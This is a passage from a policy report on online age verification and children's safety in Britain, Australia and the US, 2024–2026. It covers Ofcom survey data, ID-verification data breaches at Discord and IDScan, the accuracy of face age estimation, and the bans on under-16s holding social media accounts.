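It is uncertain whether 8% is an improvement. Ofcom also found 8% in an earlier round of tracking, with 704 children, before the largest sites had checks. It has since changed how it recruits and screens the children, and it warns against comparing the rounds. Even if they were comparable, the same figure would now mean something different, because a child who opened Pornhub in the earlier round saw pornography, while one who did so in late 2025 saw a page asking for proof of age.

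Five children visited pornography sites in both rounds. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8, but four of the five visited more sites than before. A 14-year-old boy who had previously used only Pornhub tried 25 sites and spent about an hour on them, up from 26 minutes. He spent nearly half of that hour on a single site without checks. The children were also older by the second round, and older children look for pornography more often. Five children are too few for a national estimate, but their behaviour fits the pattern in the traffic data.

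A few children accounted for most of the viewing. Ofcom left one child out of its averages because that child spent more time on pornography sites than all the others combined. All of that time was on seven sites that showed drawn or animated pornography and did not check ages.

The design of a check also affected what children could see. The children spent a total of 51 minutes on Pornhub, which showed nothing until a visitor had passed the check, and almost seven hours on XVideos, which let visitors browse preview images first. Ofcom considers Pornhub's approach safer because a site that shows previews has to make sure none of them is pornographic.

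There is less evidence for older teenagers, and it is less encouraging. In both May and December 2025, 12% of 15- to 17-year-olds online used at least one of the three most popular dating apps, which are for adults only. The December figure comes from a panel of 118 teenagers, so a moderate change in either direction could have gone undetected. The apps have since begun to tighten their checks.

### Self-harm and other harmful material

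Children reported little change on social media. Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences* (2026) compares a survey from March and April 2025 with one from November and December. The questions about harmful content went to 1,396 children aged 11 to 17 in the first survey and 1,625 in the second. The "most harmful" category covers pornography and material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

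A second comparison comes from the Molly Rose Foundation, a charity set up in memory of Molly Russell. Its *Children's exposure to suicide, self-harm, and eating disorder content on social media* (2026) questioned 1,825 pupils aged 13 to 17 at 21 schools in April and May 2026, repeating a survey from just before the duties began.

| What children reported | Ages | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
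| Any harmful content on Ofcom's list, past four weeks | 11–17 | 70% | 73% |
| The most harmful types, past four weeks | 11–17 | 30% | 31% |
| Something inappropriate that upset or scared them, past four weeks | 11–17 | 29% | 24% |
| High-risk content on suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorders, past week | 13–17 | 37% | 34% |

The fall from 37% to 34% is not statistically significant, although the charity found small declines in three types of content, including posts that show self-harm. Its "high-risk" category is broad. The most common type, which 22% of pupils had seen, was content about feeling hopeless, despairing or suicidal. Five per cent had seen posts encouraging suicide, and 10% had seen posts promoting eating disorders. Girls were twice as likely as boys to have seen high-risk content (47% against 23%).

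The drop in upsetting experiences from 29% to 24% is the most hopeful result. Ofcom suggests it may reflect a reduction in the worst material, but children's answers about the most harmful types show no such reduction. All these surveys rely on children's memories and how they interpret the categories.

As Lueks and colleagues point out, keeping harmful material from children requires a platform to classify both its users and its content. There is evidence that platforms have failed at both. Ofcom examined the four social media services that rely on age inference, comparing the number of users each treated as children with its own estimate of how many children used the service. Some services' numbers were consistently lower than Ofcom's. Part of the gap may arise because Ofcom's estimates include people who browse without logging in. Ofcom still opened an investigation into TikTok's age checks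 in July 2026. It also told platforms to replace or supplement inference with methods such as face scans and document checks, unless they could prove that inference works. That would catch more children who had lied about their birth date, but it would also mean checking many more adults.

However, a stricter age check does not protect a 15-year-old whose age the platform already knows. About six in ten of the pupils who had seen potentially harmful content saw it in a feed of suggested posts, and 76% of those who had seen high-risk content saw it on TikTok. The Molly Rose Foundation blames Ofcom for implementing the Act weakly. It wants limits on personalised recommendations until platforms meet strict safety conditions, and it opposes an Australian-style ban on young users.

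### A test of the checks themselves

The security study *X-rated Compliance Theater* (Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari, 2026) also examined how hard the checks are to evade. It surveyed 154 adult websites in four European countries and the companies that verify ages for them. It considered three kinds of people who might try to get round a check: a determined minor, an adult who wants to protect their privacy, and someone who sells access to accounts that have already passed. It tested both the verification methods, including face scans and documents, and how websites had implemented them.

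They found weaknesses across the methods and in the websites' own systems, and could exploit some of them cheaply with widely available means. They concluded that most methods were "largely ineffective in practice" and that many sites' checks served mainly to demonstrate compliance. The test shows what a motivated person can do, but not how many children get round the checks. In an Ofcom survey, 16% of 13- to 17-year-olds said they knew how to get round a strict age check and 5% said they had done so in the past year, though some may not have wanted to admit it.

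The AVPA, the verification industry's trade body, told Ofcom that attacks on age checks usually succeed only where a service has disabled or weakened its safeguards. The AVPA's members sell these systems, but Ofcom's findings partly support the claim. Four of the five social media services that checked age only when users tried to view restricted content used face scans without the safety margin that Ofcom recommends. Two of the four dating apps lacked a standard protection against faked images.

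A more fundamental defence of age checks is that they can be worth having even if a determined teenager can get around them, because they still stop children who make little effort to get in. The Children's Commissioner's *Sex is kind of broken now* reports that many children come across pornography by accident while still at primary school, and the short visits in Ofcom's tracking study suggest that checks turn many children away. However, 62% of the tracked children who visited pornography sites had arrived from a search engine at least once, which Ofcom takes as a sign that they were looking for pornography. Much of the accidental exposure that the Commissioner describes also happens on social media, where checks on pornography sites have no effect.

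Lavermicocca and colleagues accept that regulators may only be trying to prevent casual access, but argue that the systems still collect sensitive data from adults, and that a barrier which is easy to bypass may not protect children enough to justify this. Their argument is strongest against document checks. A method that reveals little about the user should stop a nine-year-old from stumbling on pornography almost as well as a passport check. Stricter methods are justified only if they also stop teenagers who are trying to get in, and the test results cast doubt on that.

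### VPNs and the proposals to restrict them

VPN use jumped when the checks began and has stayed high. Ofcom's latest estimate is that about 2.2 million people in Britain use a VPN app on a given day, up from 1.2 million before 25 July 2025. The data do not show users' ages or why they use a VPN.

Surveys suggest that children account for a minority of the increase in VPN use. In March 2026 Ofcom questioned 2,167 children aged 11 to 17, and 25% had used a VPN in the previous six months. 5% of the children surveyed said they had used one to reach content or features meant for older people. Britain has roughly 5.5 million children of these ages, so 5% would be about 275,000 over six months. The number on any one day would presumably be far lower, compared with a rise of a million daily users. But another 11% had used a VPN without saying why, which would add up to about 600,000 more. In a separate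 survey in October 2025, 4% of parents said their child had started using a VPN in the previous three months.

Ofcom surveyed more than 5,000 people aged 16 and over who had viewed pornography online. Among current users who had refused to prove their age or had ways round age checks, 96% mentioned concerns about personal data. Some feared leaks like the one at Discord in 2025, which exposed images of identity documents.

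Politicians nevertheless treated VPNs mainly as a child safety problem. In August 2025 Rachel de Souza, the Children's Commissioner for England, called for age checks on VPN services. In January 2026 the House of Lords voted for an amendment to the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill requiring the government to introduce them, and ministers consulted on limiting children's use of VPNs. The bill has since become law and lets ministers restrict children's access to internet services that they specify. Ministers announced restrictions in June 2026 that, as Ofcom describes them, cover social media and features such as livestreaming, but not VPNs.

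Supporters of a VPN rule can argue that location-based age checks are incomplete while a free app can make users appear to be abroad. But the rule would require adults to prove their age before using a tool that many chose for privacy. Children use VPNs for privacy too. In research by the online safety charity Childnet, 38% of young VPN users said they wanted to stay safe online and protect their privacy, the most common answer. The rule would also be hard to enforce against foreign VPN companies, for the same reason that Ofcom struggles to police thousands of small pornography sites.

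### Lawful material behind the checks

Within days of the July deadline, BBC journalists found that X and Reddit had put news and political material behind age checks. The material included a speech in Parliament about grooming gangs, a Reddit community about the war in Ukraine, and a video of a man in Gaza searching rubble for his family. No bodies were visible in the video, and X lifted the restriction after the BBC asked about it. These examples do not show how much lawful material the platforms restricted. But the Act's rules on violence concern graphic or realistic depictions, not news or political debate in general, so the platforms appear to have gone further than the law required in these cases.

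Such mistakes affect adults as well as children, because most adults on these platforms have not proved their age. On the five social media services in Ofcom's sample that check age only at restricted content, between 2% and 5% of active users completed a check in each month from July to November 2025. That is about one user in six over the whole period, even if nobody completed more than one check. Many of the others may never have tried to open anything restricted, but if a platform wrongly hides a post, they have to prove their age to read it. A 17-year-old cannot get past a correctly working check, although the grooming-gangs speech remained freely available on Parliament's website.

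## Data leaks, wrong decisions and people without documents, 2024–2026

### Discord's age appeals

Adults who prove their age have to trust whoever handles the proof. Discord, a chat platform, began checking British users' ages in 2025 to comply with the Online Safety Act. Users could scan their face, and the company k-ID estimated their age. Anyone who disputed the estimate could appeal by sending a photograph of an identity document for a person to review. According to EFF's *Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach* (2026), these photographs went through Discord's general customer-support ticketing system.

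In autumn 2025 hackers got into Discord's customer support data and tried to extort a ransom. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) estimates that they may have obtained photographs of identity documents from about 70,000 users. They could also see names, usernames, email and IP addresses, and messages to support staff, but not passwords. 404 Media's *The Discord Hack is Every User's Worst Nightmare* reports that the hackers then posted some people's documents online. When a stolen passport is linked to a username, it also reveals who has been writing under that pseudonym.

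Discord blamed the loss of the images on 5CA, a customer-support contractor. 5CA told SecurityWeek that nobody had hacked it, that the incident happened outside its systems and that human error may have caused it. It also denied ever handling government IDs for Discord, according to Engadget's *The company Discord blamed for its recent breach says it wasn't hacked*. The hackers claimed to have more than 2.1 million identity documents, 30 times Discord's figure.

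DT Next's *Grave consequences* reports that Discord had said it did "not permanently store personal identity documents or video selfies" and deleted them once it had confirmed a user's age group. Biometric Update's *Discord partner's manual age verification data breach includes selfies* notes that no regulation required Discord to keep the images. If Discord had deleted each document when it decided the appeal, the hackers would have found only those from appeals still open. A deletion rule could not have protected those, because reviewers still needed to see them.

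British data protection law already prohibited keeping personal data longer than necessary, but the rule apparently did not prevent this in the support queue. The American deletion rules would not have helped, since most of them apply to pornography sites.

Companies also have reasons to keep evidence of their age checks. Techdirt's *Hackers Expose The Massive Surveillance Stack Hiding Inside Your "Age Verification" Check* argues that platforms must store images and logs long enough to defend their decisions to regulators. The Australian government's 2025 trial of age-check technology found that some vendors were building tools, without being told to, that would let regulators, police or coroners retrace how a person had proved their age. The trial's report warned that this meant collecting and keeping data unnecessarily.

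Discord stopped using the contractor and handed document checks to specialist companies. In February 2026 it announced age checks worldwide, including in countries that did not require them, then postponed the plan after users protested. Discord's *Getting Global Age Assurance Right* promises that vendors will delete documents, in most cases immediately, and that face scans will never leave the user's phone. Discord dropped one vendor, Persona, for failing to meet the face-scan requirement. These changes remove the weakness that the hackers exploited, though EFF objects that users still have little way to check whether the companies keep these promises.

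### The IDScan leak and others

A much larger leak came from in-person ID checks. IDScan.net, a company in Louisiana, makes scanners that car-hire firms, cannabis shops and entertainment venues use to check customers' licences for age or identity. On 1 September 2026 the journalist Brian Krebs reported on Krebs on Security (2026) that a criminal service called Nexus was selling scans of more than 153 million American and Canadian driving licences. He found his own licence and his mother's among them, with timestamps a few seconds apart. They had handed them over together at a Hertz counter in June 2025.

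IDScan's own estimate is far lower. The company told Illinois officials that the breach affected 13 to 15 million people, according to *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* (Whittaker, 2026). *IDScan Breach Filing* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that a later filing lists 13 million. Some people's licences may appear several times, but repeat scans would explain the whole gap only if each person appeared ten to twelve times. IDScan didn't explain how it reached its figure.

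IDScan says the hackers had access from early April to 2 September 2026. If so, Krebs's licence had been on its servers for about nine months when they gained access. Krebs (2026), in *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms*, found documentation stating that IDScan keeps every scan by default and that only customers on more expensive plans can have scans erased. The seller claimed to have been copying data for over a year, in which case the thieves may have taken the Hertz scan soon after it was made.

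A duty to delete each scan immediately would have prevented most of this leak, although thieves with live access could still have copied new scans. Most of these businesses had no such duty. Craig Keefner, an industry analyst quoted by Krebs, notes that Illinois requires cannabis shops to scan every customer's ID electronically but sets no time limit for keeping the image. He says that state age-check laws do little to stop vendors keeping scans. This overstates the problem for pornography laws, since 23 of the 25 that Liu and Scheffler examined restrict retention, but those laws do not cover ID checks in shops. Keefner's trade group also found that ten of 26 scanning equipment vendors published nothing about how long they keep identity images.

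Larry Baldwin, a security researcher whose licence was also for sale, told Krebs on Security that the service endangered people who cannot easily change their appearance, such as those hiding from a violent partner or living under witness protection. Krebs's record included infrared and ultraviolet images of his licence, which show hidden security features. Experts warned that forgers could use such images to defeat automated document readers elsewhere.

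Other exposures differ in what a deletion rule could have done:

- **AU10TIX (2024).** This identity verification company left login details exposed online for more than a year. A researcher used them to enter a logging system with links to people's names, birth dates and other data, as EFF reported. Deleting the passport photographs would not have been enough, because the logs held personal details too.
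- **Tea (2025).** This app, on which women share information about men they date, asked new users for a selfie and photo ID. Hackers obtained thousands of these images. The company said it had kept them to meet law enforcement requirements on cyberbullying, so a deletion rule with an exception for police needs might have changed nothing.
- **National registries.** Security Affairs' *88 ID Verification Breaches Show the Cost of Collecting Identity Data* mentions a 2026 breach affecting 11.7 million people at ANTS, the agency that issues French identity documents. A registry has to keep its records, so deletion rules for age verifiers are no help here.

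The 88 breaches show that leaks are common, but they don't show the risk of any single check, because nobody knows how many checks these organisations made in total. Some reports also look weaker when examined. Researchers linked an unprotected database of a billion records to the verification company IDMerit, but the company disputed the finding, according to Biometric Update's *IDMerit disputes report of 1B records exposed in unsecured ID verification database*.

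Politicians who support age checks have begun to ask about the data the checks collect. In November 2026 Marsha Blackburn, the co-sponsor of KOSA, and members of both parties wrote to IDScan and four other verification companies to ask how long they keep personal information. *Canadian regulator opens probe of IDScan for allegedly violating data privacy laws* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Canada's privacy commissioner is investigating IDScan's security.

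### How often face estimation is wrong

Discord held images of users' passports because those users had disputed the software's estimates of their age from their faces. The most thorough independent test of such software comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For a report published in May 2024, NIST tested six companies' programs on about 11.5 million photographs from visa files, police records, immigration applications and border crossings. It measured mean absolute error, the average number of years by which estimates were too high or too low. On visa photographs, the error was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 in NIST's previous test in 2014.

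No program was best on every kind of photograph. Accuracy depended on image quality and on the person's age, sex and region of birth. The error was almost always larger for women than for men, and NIST could not say why. NIST grouped people by region of birth rather than skin tone, so the results are only indirect evidence about skin tone.

An average error of three years mainly affects people near the age limit. Ofcom's safety margin is meant to allow for this, but it also sends many young adults to a second check.

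The Australian trial tested about 60 products from 48 companies, including facial age estimation for a minimum age of 16. The software wrongly rejected 8.5% of 16-year-olds and 2.6% of 17-year-olds. Among 100,000 teenagers of each age, that would be 11,100 people old enough for an account. According to the trial's report, facial age estimation is unreliable within two or three years of the limit and needs a second method there. The trial was run by a British company that certifies age-check products, which made it independent of the vendors but still part of the industry.

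The same report described accuracy as broadly consistent across demographic groups, but found weaker results for non-white users, older adults, and women and girls near the age limit. It also said developers had too little data on Indigenous Australians. EFF calls face estimation "notoriously unreliable" for people of colour, transgender and nonbinary people, and people with disabilities, but gives no figures. The Australian results support the claim that accuracy is uneven for people of colour, but don't suggest that the software fails most of them.

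Discord concedes that age inference will also put a small percentage of accounts in the wrong age group. It has more than 200 million monthly users, so a 1% error rate would misplace more than two million people. They can correct the mistake, but only by going through another age check.

### People without documents

Sending doubtful cases to a document check works only for people who have documents. The best American figures come from research on voting. In 2023 the University of Maryland and VoteRiders, a group that helps people obtain voter ID, surveyed citizens of voting age. They estimated that nearly 21 million had no current driving licence and about 2.6 million had no government photo ID. Some 18% of Black citizens had no licence, compared with 15% of Hispanic citizens and 5% of white citizens. The survey excluded non-citizen residents, some of whom would find it harder to get a document.

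EFF also counts people whose documents show an old address, which would add tens of millions more. Counting them is less convincing for age checks than for voting, because moving house does not change a birth date. An outdated licence is a problem only if the verifier compares the address with another record or rejects expired documents.

Government research in 2021, before Britain introduced voter ID, found that about 2% of eligible voters had no photo ID, even counting expired documents. That year's census found that 13.5% of residents of England and Wales, about eight million people, had no passport. A service that accepts only passports therefore excludes far more people than one that also accepts driving licences.

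The problem is worse for young adults. In the American survey, 41% of citizens aged 18 to 24 had no licence showing their current name and address. Face scans are also most likely to flag adults of this age as possible minors, so young adults are the most likely to need a document and among the least likely to have an up-to-date one. Age checks through a bank help some of them, but about 4% of American households had no bank account in 2023.

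European Commission guidelines say that an age-check method should not exclude users because of disability, language or ethnic origin, and that a platform must choose the least intrusive method where several work equally well, according to Lueks and colleagues. Offering several methods therefore helps excluded users more than improving any single one, but it also gives a determined teenager more ways to get round the check.

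### Reading and speaking without giving a name

A perfectly secure and accurate check could still discourage people from reading or speaking. American courts have recognised this harm in several cases. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court sided with a woman whom Ohio had fined for handing out unsigned leaflets about a school tax. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law under which the post office held back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee returned a card asking for it. People could still get the material, but they would hesitate to put their request on record.

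The nearest precedent concerned sexual material and children. In 1992 Congress required cable companies to block channels showing "patently offensive" programmes unless a subscriber asked for them in writing. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Denver Area Educational Telecommunications Consortium v. FCC* (1996), partly because subscribers would fear for their reputations if the company disclosed the list of people who had asked. In *Paxton*, however, Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that the stigma of watching pornography had never exempted the industry from otherwise valid regulation.

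German law goes further and requires digital services to allow anonymous or pseudonymous use where this is technically feasible and reasonable. Lueks and colleagues, who cite the statute, see a possible conflict with age checks that require an account. The word "reasonable" leaves courts room to accept some checks, particularly for pornography, where Germany has required strict ones for over 20 years.

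The moral argument depends on who needs anonymity. EFF mentions gay and transgender teenagers, survivors of abuse, and political dissidents, who use aliases to find support or speak safely. It argues that people will hold back if they believe someone could trace their words to their ID, even when nobody can. Research on government surveillance provides some evidence for this. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell abruptly after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance. The articles were lawful to read, and Wikipedia did not ask readers for their names. But people may fear an intelligence agency more than an age verifier, so age checks may not have an effect of the same size.

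Risius and Sedlmeir (2026), in *Age verification online can be done safely and privately*, reply that cryptographic checks can confirm age while protecting anonymity. Such checks would answer the objection that someone can trace the user, but they would answer EFF's point about trust only if ordinary users trusted them.

The number of adults who leave a site rather than complete an age check is hard to measure. The falls in traffic in Louisiana and Britain also include children and people who returned through a VPN. In polls, adults may say they would refuse a check but then comply when they want to see something. The evidence supports the claim that many adults avoid checks on pornography sites. There is much less evidence for news, health information or political discussion, where losing readers would matter more to public debate.

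Users also lose more by refusing an age check on some services than on others. Someone who declines Discord's check keeps their account, friends and private messages but cannot open age-restricted content or change certain safety settings. Some communities had used the age-restricted setting for politics and other difficult subjects rather than for sexual material, so Discord promised them a separate kind of channel.

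### The comparison with shops and bars

Supporters of age checks reply, as Justice Thomas did in *Paxton*, that adults already show ID to buy alcohol. The comparison is sound in principle, since a small inconvenience to adults does not make an age limit illegitimate.

The comparison with a clerk checking ID is weaker on records and sensitivity, as Justice Kagan objected in the same case, because a traditional clerk hands the card back and keeps no record of the customer's tastes. Online verification can also put far more people's details at risk than a clerk could, as IDScan alone handles more than 21 million verifications a month.

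The IDScan leak complicates the contrast, because many shops now scan IDs instead of just looking at them. Customers in a cannabis shop may assume that the assistant is only checking their birth date while a machine sends a full copy of the licence to a company they have never heard of. Techdirt cites a similar case, the 2024 leak of a database of identity checks that Australian bars had to carry out. A face scan that runs on the user's own phone and discards the image reveals less than either of these systems. It is closer to a clerk's glance, though a clerk is usually better placed to notice when a child has brought an older brother to buy for them.

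## Account bans for under-16s in Australia and Britain, 2024–2027

The age checks that Britain introduced in July 2025 were meant to keep children away from certain material, such as pornography and self-harm posts. A 14-year-old could still have an Instagram account if the platform kept that material from her. Australia, and then Britain, decided to keep under-16s off whole services, regardless of the content.

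Under a ban on accounts for under-16s, a platform can no longer avoid age checks by banning harmful posts for everyone or by giving every user the children's settings, because the law now restricts who may hold an account. Every user's age therefore matters, including that of someone who only follows a gardening group.

### Australia's Act

In 2024 Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, began work on a state ban after his wife urged him to read *The Anxious Generation*, Jonathan Haidt's book on social media and children's mental health. News Corp's newspapers used the stories of bereaved parents to campaign for an age limit, and both main national parties took up the idea. The federal government introduced its bill on 21 November 2024. A Senate committee gave the public one day to comment and received about 15,000 submissions. Parliament passed the Online Safety Amendment (Social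 Media Minimum Age) Act on 29 November.

Since 10 December 2025, platforms have had to take "reasonable steps" to prevent Australians under 16 from holding accounts, or risk a fine of up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty, and parents cannot consent to an exception. The eSafety Commissioner (eSafety), the country's online safety regulator, concluded that the law covered Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. The law did not cover Messenger, Discord or the gaming platform Roblox.

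Finding children on a platform does not prove that the company broke the law. To win a penalty in court, eSafety has to show which steps the company could have taken, how well they would have worked, what they would have cost and which ones it took. The regulator told platforms in advance that self-declaration alone would not be enough.

A platform may ask for an identity document, such as a passport, only if it also offers another way to prove age, such as a face scan. This rule helps people without documents, but it helps them less when the scan gets their age wrong and a document is the only other option. The rule is also evidence against the idea that the Act's sponsors wanted to collect identities.

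### Accounts removed and accounts kept

Platforms in Australia removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December 2025, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*. Privacy Laws & Business' *Australia's new social media law beginning to have an impact* reports another 310,000 by March 2026. Meta had removed more than 750,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts by the end of June (Meta, 2026). Its total had reached 1,536,000 by the law's first anniversary, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026).

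These figures are for accounts, not children. Australia has roughly two million children aged 10 to 15, and only about half of them were using their own account before the ban, so the first 4.7 million removals come to more than four for each child who was using one. Many children have accounts on several platforms, and the total probably includes spare and abandoned accounts.

Surveys give a better idea of how many children left. *Early days, early insights* (2026), which the regulator eSafety produced with Stanford University's Social Media Lab, surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the ban and again in March and April 2026.

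| Children aged 10–15 | Before the ban | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had their own account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Agreed that most children their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Agreed that children without it were missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |

About 13% of the children had lost or given up all their accounts, but most of this group still used a restricted platform without an account. Only 3% of the whole sample had both lost their accounts and stopped using the platforms. Another 5% had an account they had not had before.

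Of the children who still had an account, 50.2% said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. For 37.1%, the account already listed an age of 16 or over, and 18.2% said a check had got their age wrong. Only 7.4% said they had used a VPN, which most had little need for because platforms were not effectively stopping them.

Independent researchers found much the same. A University of Newcastle team followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 and found that more than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms after three months, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Daily use was stable among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly at 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16, whom the ban does not cover. If use at 14 and 15 would otherwise have risen too, the ban reduced it by somewhat more than the observed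 fall.

In the most recent survey, conducted in July 2026, 105 of 136 participants aged 14 and 15 had kept or created an account, according to Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026). Only 60 had received an age-verification request. Their daily use was similar to that of a different group surveyed in February 2024. The sample is small and the two groups may differ, but the results give no sign that enforcement had become much tighter by July.

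In March 2026 the regulator, eSafety, announced "significant concerns" about Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube in *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*. Its compliance report, *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), found that some platforms had encouraged users who had already declared an age under 16 to try an age check, and that some let them repeat the same check until they passed. Repeated attempts can defeat even a fairly good check. If a face scan wrongly passed a 15-year-old one time in five, and each attempt were independent, about two-thirds of 15-year-olds would get through within five attempts.

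*eSafety puts five social platforms on notice* (Mediaweek, 2026) reported that eSafety expected to decide on enforcement by mid-2026. Its investigation was still open in December, according to *Under pressure from Australia, Meta says it has removed 1.5 million under-16* (Smalley, 2026). The government has said it will double the maximum penalty and let the regulator compel platforms to show what they have done (FBC News).

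### Whether children felt better

eSafety found no change in children's sleep, self-esteem, psychological distress or general wellbeing after three months. This says little about whether leaving social media helps children, because so few had left. Asked directly, 65.4% said the law had made no difference to them, 19.9% reported a negative effect and 11.5% a positive one. Before the ban, 43.8% had expected a negative effect.

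Among children who had used social media in the past month, the share whose parents did not know about it rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. Some children may have started hiding their use, or some parents may have assumed the law had ended it.

The ban may help children more if they have never had an account. *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) describes research at the University of New South Wales suggesting that the age of first use matters, as do parents and schools. The research did not test the ban, and any such benefit would take years to appear.

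### How children got round the checks

Nansen, Sandberg and colleagues (2026), in *From Phreaking to Sneaking*, held five focus groups with 15 Australians aged 12 to 16 in the weeks after the ban began. Some participants had never faced a check, and others had lost an account but got it back within days. Those who met a real obstacle gave false details, opened new accounts, borrowed an older person's identity or face, or changed how they appeared to the camera. They learned these methods from friends, at school and on social media.

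Fifteen volunteers cannot show how common each method is, but what they said helps to explain the survey results. Many had lied about their age years earlier to get past the platforms' old minimum of 13, so their existing accounts showed the wrong age. Parents could be more effective than software. One girl skipped a face scan because she wasn't sure her parents would allow it, and a 15-year-old boy pointed out that a mother can delete the app. Some participants recognised that stricter checks, using identity documents or government databases, would create privacy problems.

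### Families acting together and children's rights

Supporters of a ban argue that parents cannot solve the problem individually. If 25 pupils in a class of 30 arrange their weekends on Snapchat, a parent who forbids it also leaves their child out of the plans. Many parents therefore give in, even if most would prefer that nobody in the class used it. Parental controls don't solve this, because each parent controls only their own child's phone. A law for everyone lets a family refuse without isolating its child, and it can work even if it doesn't stop every teenager. The Australian government likens the ban to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*.

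Some evidence supports this argument. Fewer children now think that everyone their age is on social media or that those without it are missing out. The share of parents who felt pressure to conform to what other parents allowed fell from 22.6% to 17.3%, although eSafety found a clear decline only among parents of 10- to 12-year-olds.

If most children evade a ban, those who obey it are still left out. One teenager told the regulator, "It's unfair just because I follow the rules I miss out." A 12-year-old in the focus groups thought a ban would work "if it banned everyone", because then nobody would feel left out.

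According to Lueks and colleagues, opponents argue that social media is so much a part of children's lives that blocking it may infringe their rights to information, education and free expression. Opponents can accept that social media can be harmful and still make this argument. Before Australia's ban, one teenager worried about how to swap shifts at work, which staff arranged on Snapchat, and others feared losing touch with relatives overseas. Messaging services, which the ban does not cover, can replace some of these uses. The share of children using them at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, though the first survey ran into the summer holidays, which may have affected the comparison.

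Children without accounts can often watch but not post, as under Florida's law, and messaging cannot replace speaking in public. The ban also removes protections that depend on having an account, such as default settings for teenagers, as Reddit argues in a challenge before Australia's High Court. In a separate case, a campaign group and two 15-year-olds argue that the ban breaches the freedom of political communication implied in the constitution. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) reported that hearings were due in November 2026.

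The objection about rights will matter more if enforcement improves. Most children with accounts have kept them so far, and have therefore lost and gained little.

### Britain follows

The British government consulted on a ban from March to May 2026 and received more than 116,000 responses. Among respondents, nine in ten parents supported a ban for under-16s, and two-thirds of young people agreed that under-16s should not be allowed on at least some platforms. Respondents chose to take part, so these figures do not measure national opinion. On 15 June the government decided to copy the Australian model, as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced in *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026). The same package included a minimum age of 18 for romantic companion chatbots.

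Ministers laid the regulations before Parliament on 8 December, and the ban is due to start on 26 May 2027. DCMS's *Childhood first* (2026), from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, describes which services it will cover. Users must be able to view other people's content, and the service must meet at least one of two further conditions:

- It has an infinite feed.
- It lets users interact prominently with each other and uses persuasive features, such as displayed likes, disappearing stories or recommendation algorithms.

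The government expects this definition to cover nine of Australia's ten platforms (all but Kick), plus Discord and Pinterest. Pinterest was one of the services that more Australian children used after the ban (21.8%, up from 16.6%). Messaging, educational and music services remain open to children. Ofcom will publish the final list in May, so companies may have less than four weeks' notice.

Britain has tried to learn from Australia's difficulties. Platforms must use "highly effective" age checks, the standard that already applies to pornography. The government also plans rules to stop platforms from offering features such as infinite feeds to people without accounts, which would affect the many children who watch without logging in. Adults who browse anonymously would lose those features too, unless the platform found a way to check their age.

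### Adults who may not need a new check

A ban on children's accounts could mean checking tens of millions of adults. DCMS's *Fact sheet* (2026) says that many adults will not have to do anything because their account is more than 16 years old, has a linked credit card or uses an email address that has been age-verified in another way. Some adults have already passed a check under the Online Safety Act. The government suggests that a face scan could be enough for the rest.

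An account's age is good evidence that its holder is at least 16, since nobody under 16 could have opened an account more than 16 years ago, although accounts can change hands. When the ban starts, this method will cover only accounts opened before late May 2011, when Snapchat, TikTok and Discord did not yet exist. Someone who had joined Facebook by that date at 13, its minimum age, will be at least 29 when the ban starts. The method will therefore help few people in their late teens and early twenties, whom face-scanning software is most likely to mistake for children.

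A credit card can help show age only for people who have paid for something on the platform, and most social media is free. The platform or its payment processor must also tell credit cards from debit cards, which children can hold, and a child's account may have a parent's card attached. Checking an email address can mean sending it to an outside company, which then learns that the address's owner has an account on the platform.

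Adults who pass in these ways don't have to do anything, but the platform still assesses them. It has to examine the creation dates, payment details or email addresses of its British users and record a result for each account. People gave it some of this information to log in or to pay, and the platform now uses it to judge their age. This is still much less intrusive than collecting passports, and the platform already knows when each account was created.

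The British government has not estimated how many adults will not need a new check. Ofcom will decide which methods are good enough to show that someone is over 16. Despite its doubts about age inference, it may well accept an account opened in 2008 as evidence. A 20-year-old who joined TikTok in 2023, has no credit card and uses a new email address will probably have to scan their face or show a document.

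## Moving the check to app stores, operating systems and digital wallets, 2024–2026

A 20-year-old who proves her age to TikTok may have to do it again for Discord, Reddit and a dating app, often through a different verification company. Each check can leave another copy of her face or passport on someone's server. Lawmakers have therefore sought to check age once and let many services reuse the result. American states have assigned this check to app stores and operating systems, while the European Union is building a credential that people keep on their phones.

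### App stores

Utah passed the first App Store Accountability Act in March 2025, and Texas and Louisiana followed within months. Texas's *S.B. No. 2420* (Texas Legislature, 2025) requires app stores to use a "commercially reasonable" method to verify the age category (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult) of everyone in the state who opens an account. If the customer is a minor, the store must link the account to that of a parent or guardian whom it has verified as an adult. The parent or guardian must then approve the child's downloads and purchases.

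The store sends the age category and the parent's decision to the app's developer. In Texas the developer must delete this information immediately after using it, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Key Developments With State App Store Accountability Acts* (2026). Utah will extend the check to people who opened their accounts before its law takes effect.

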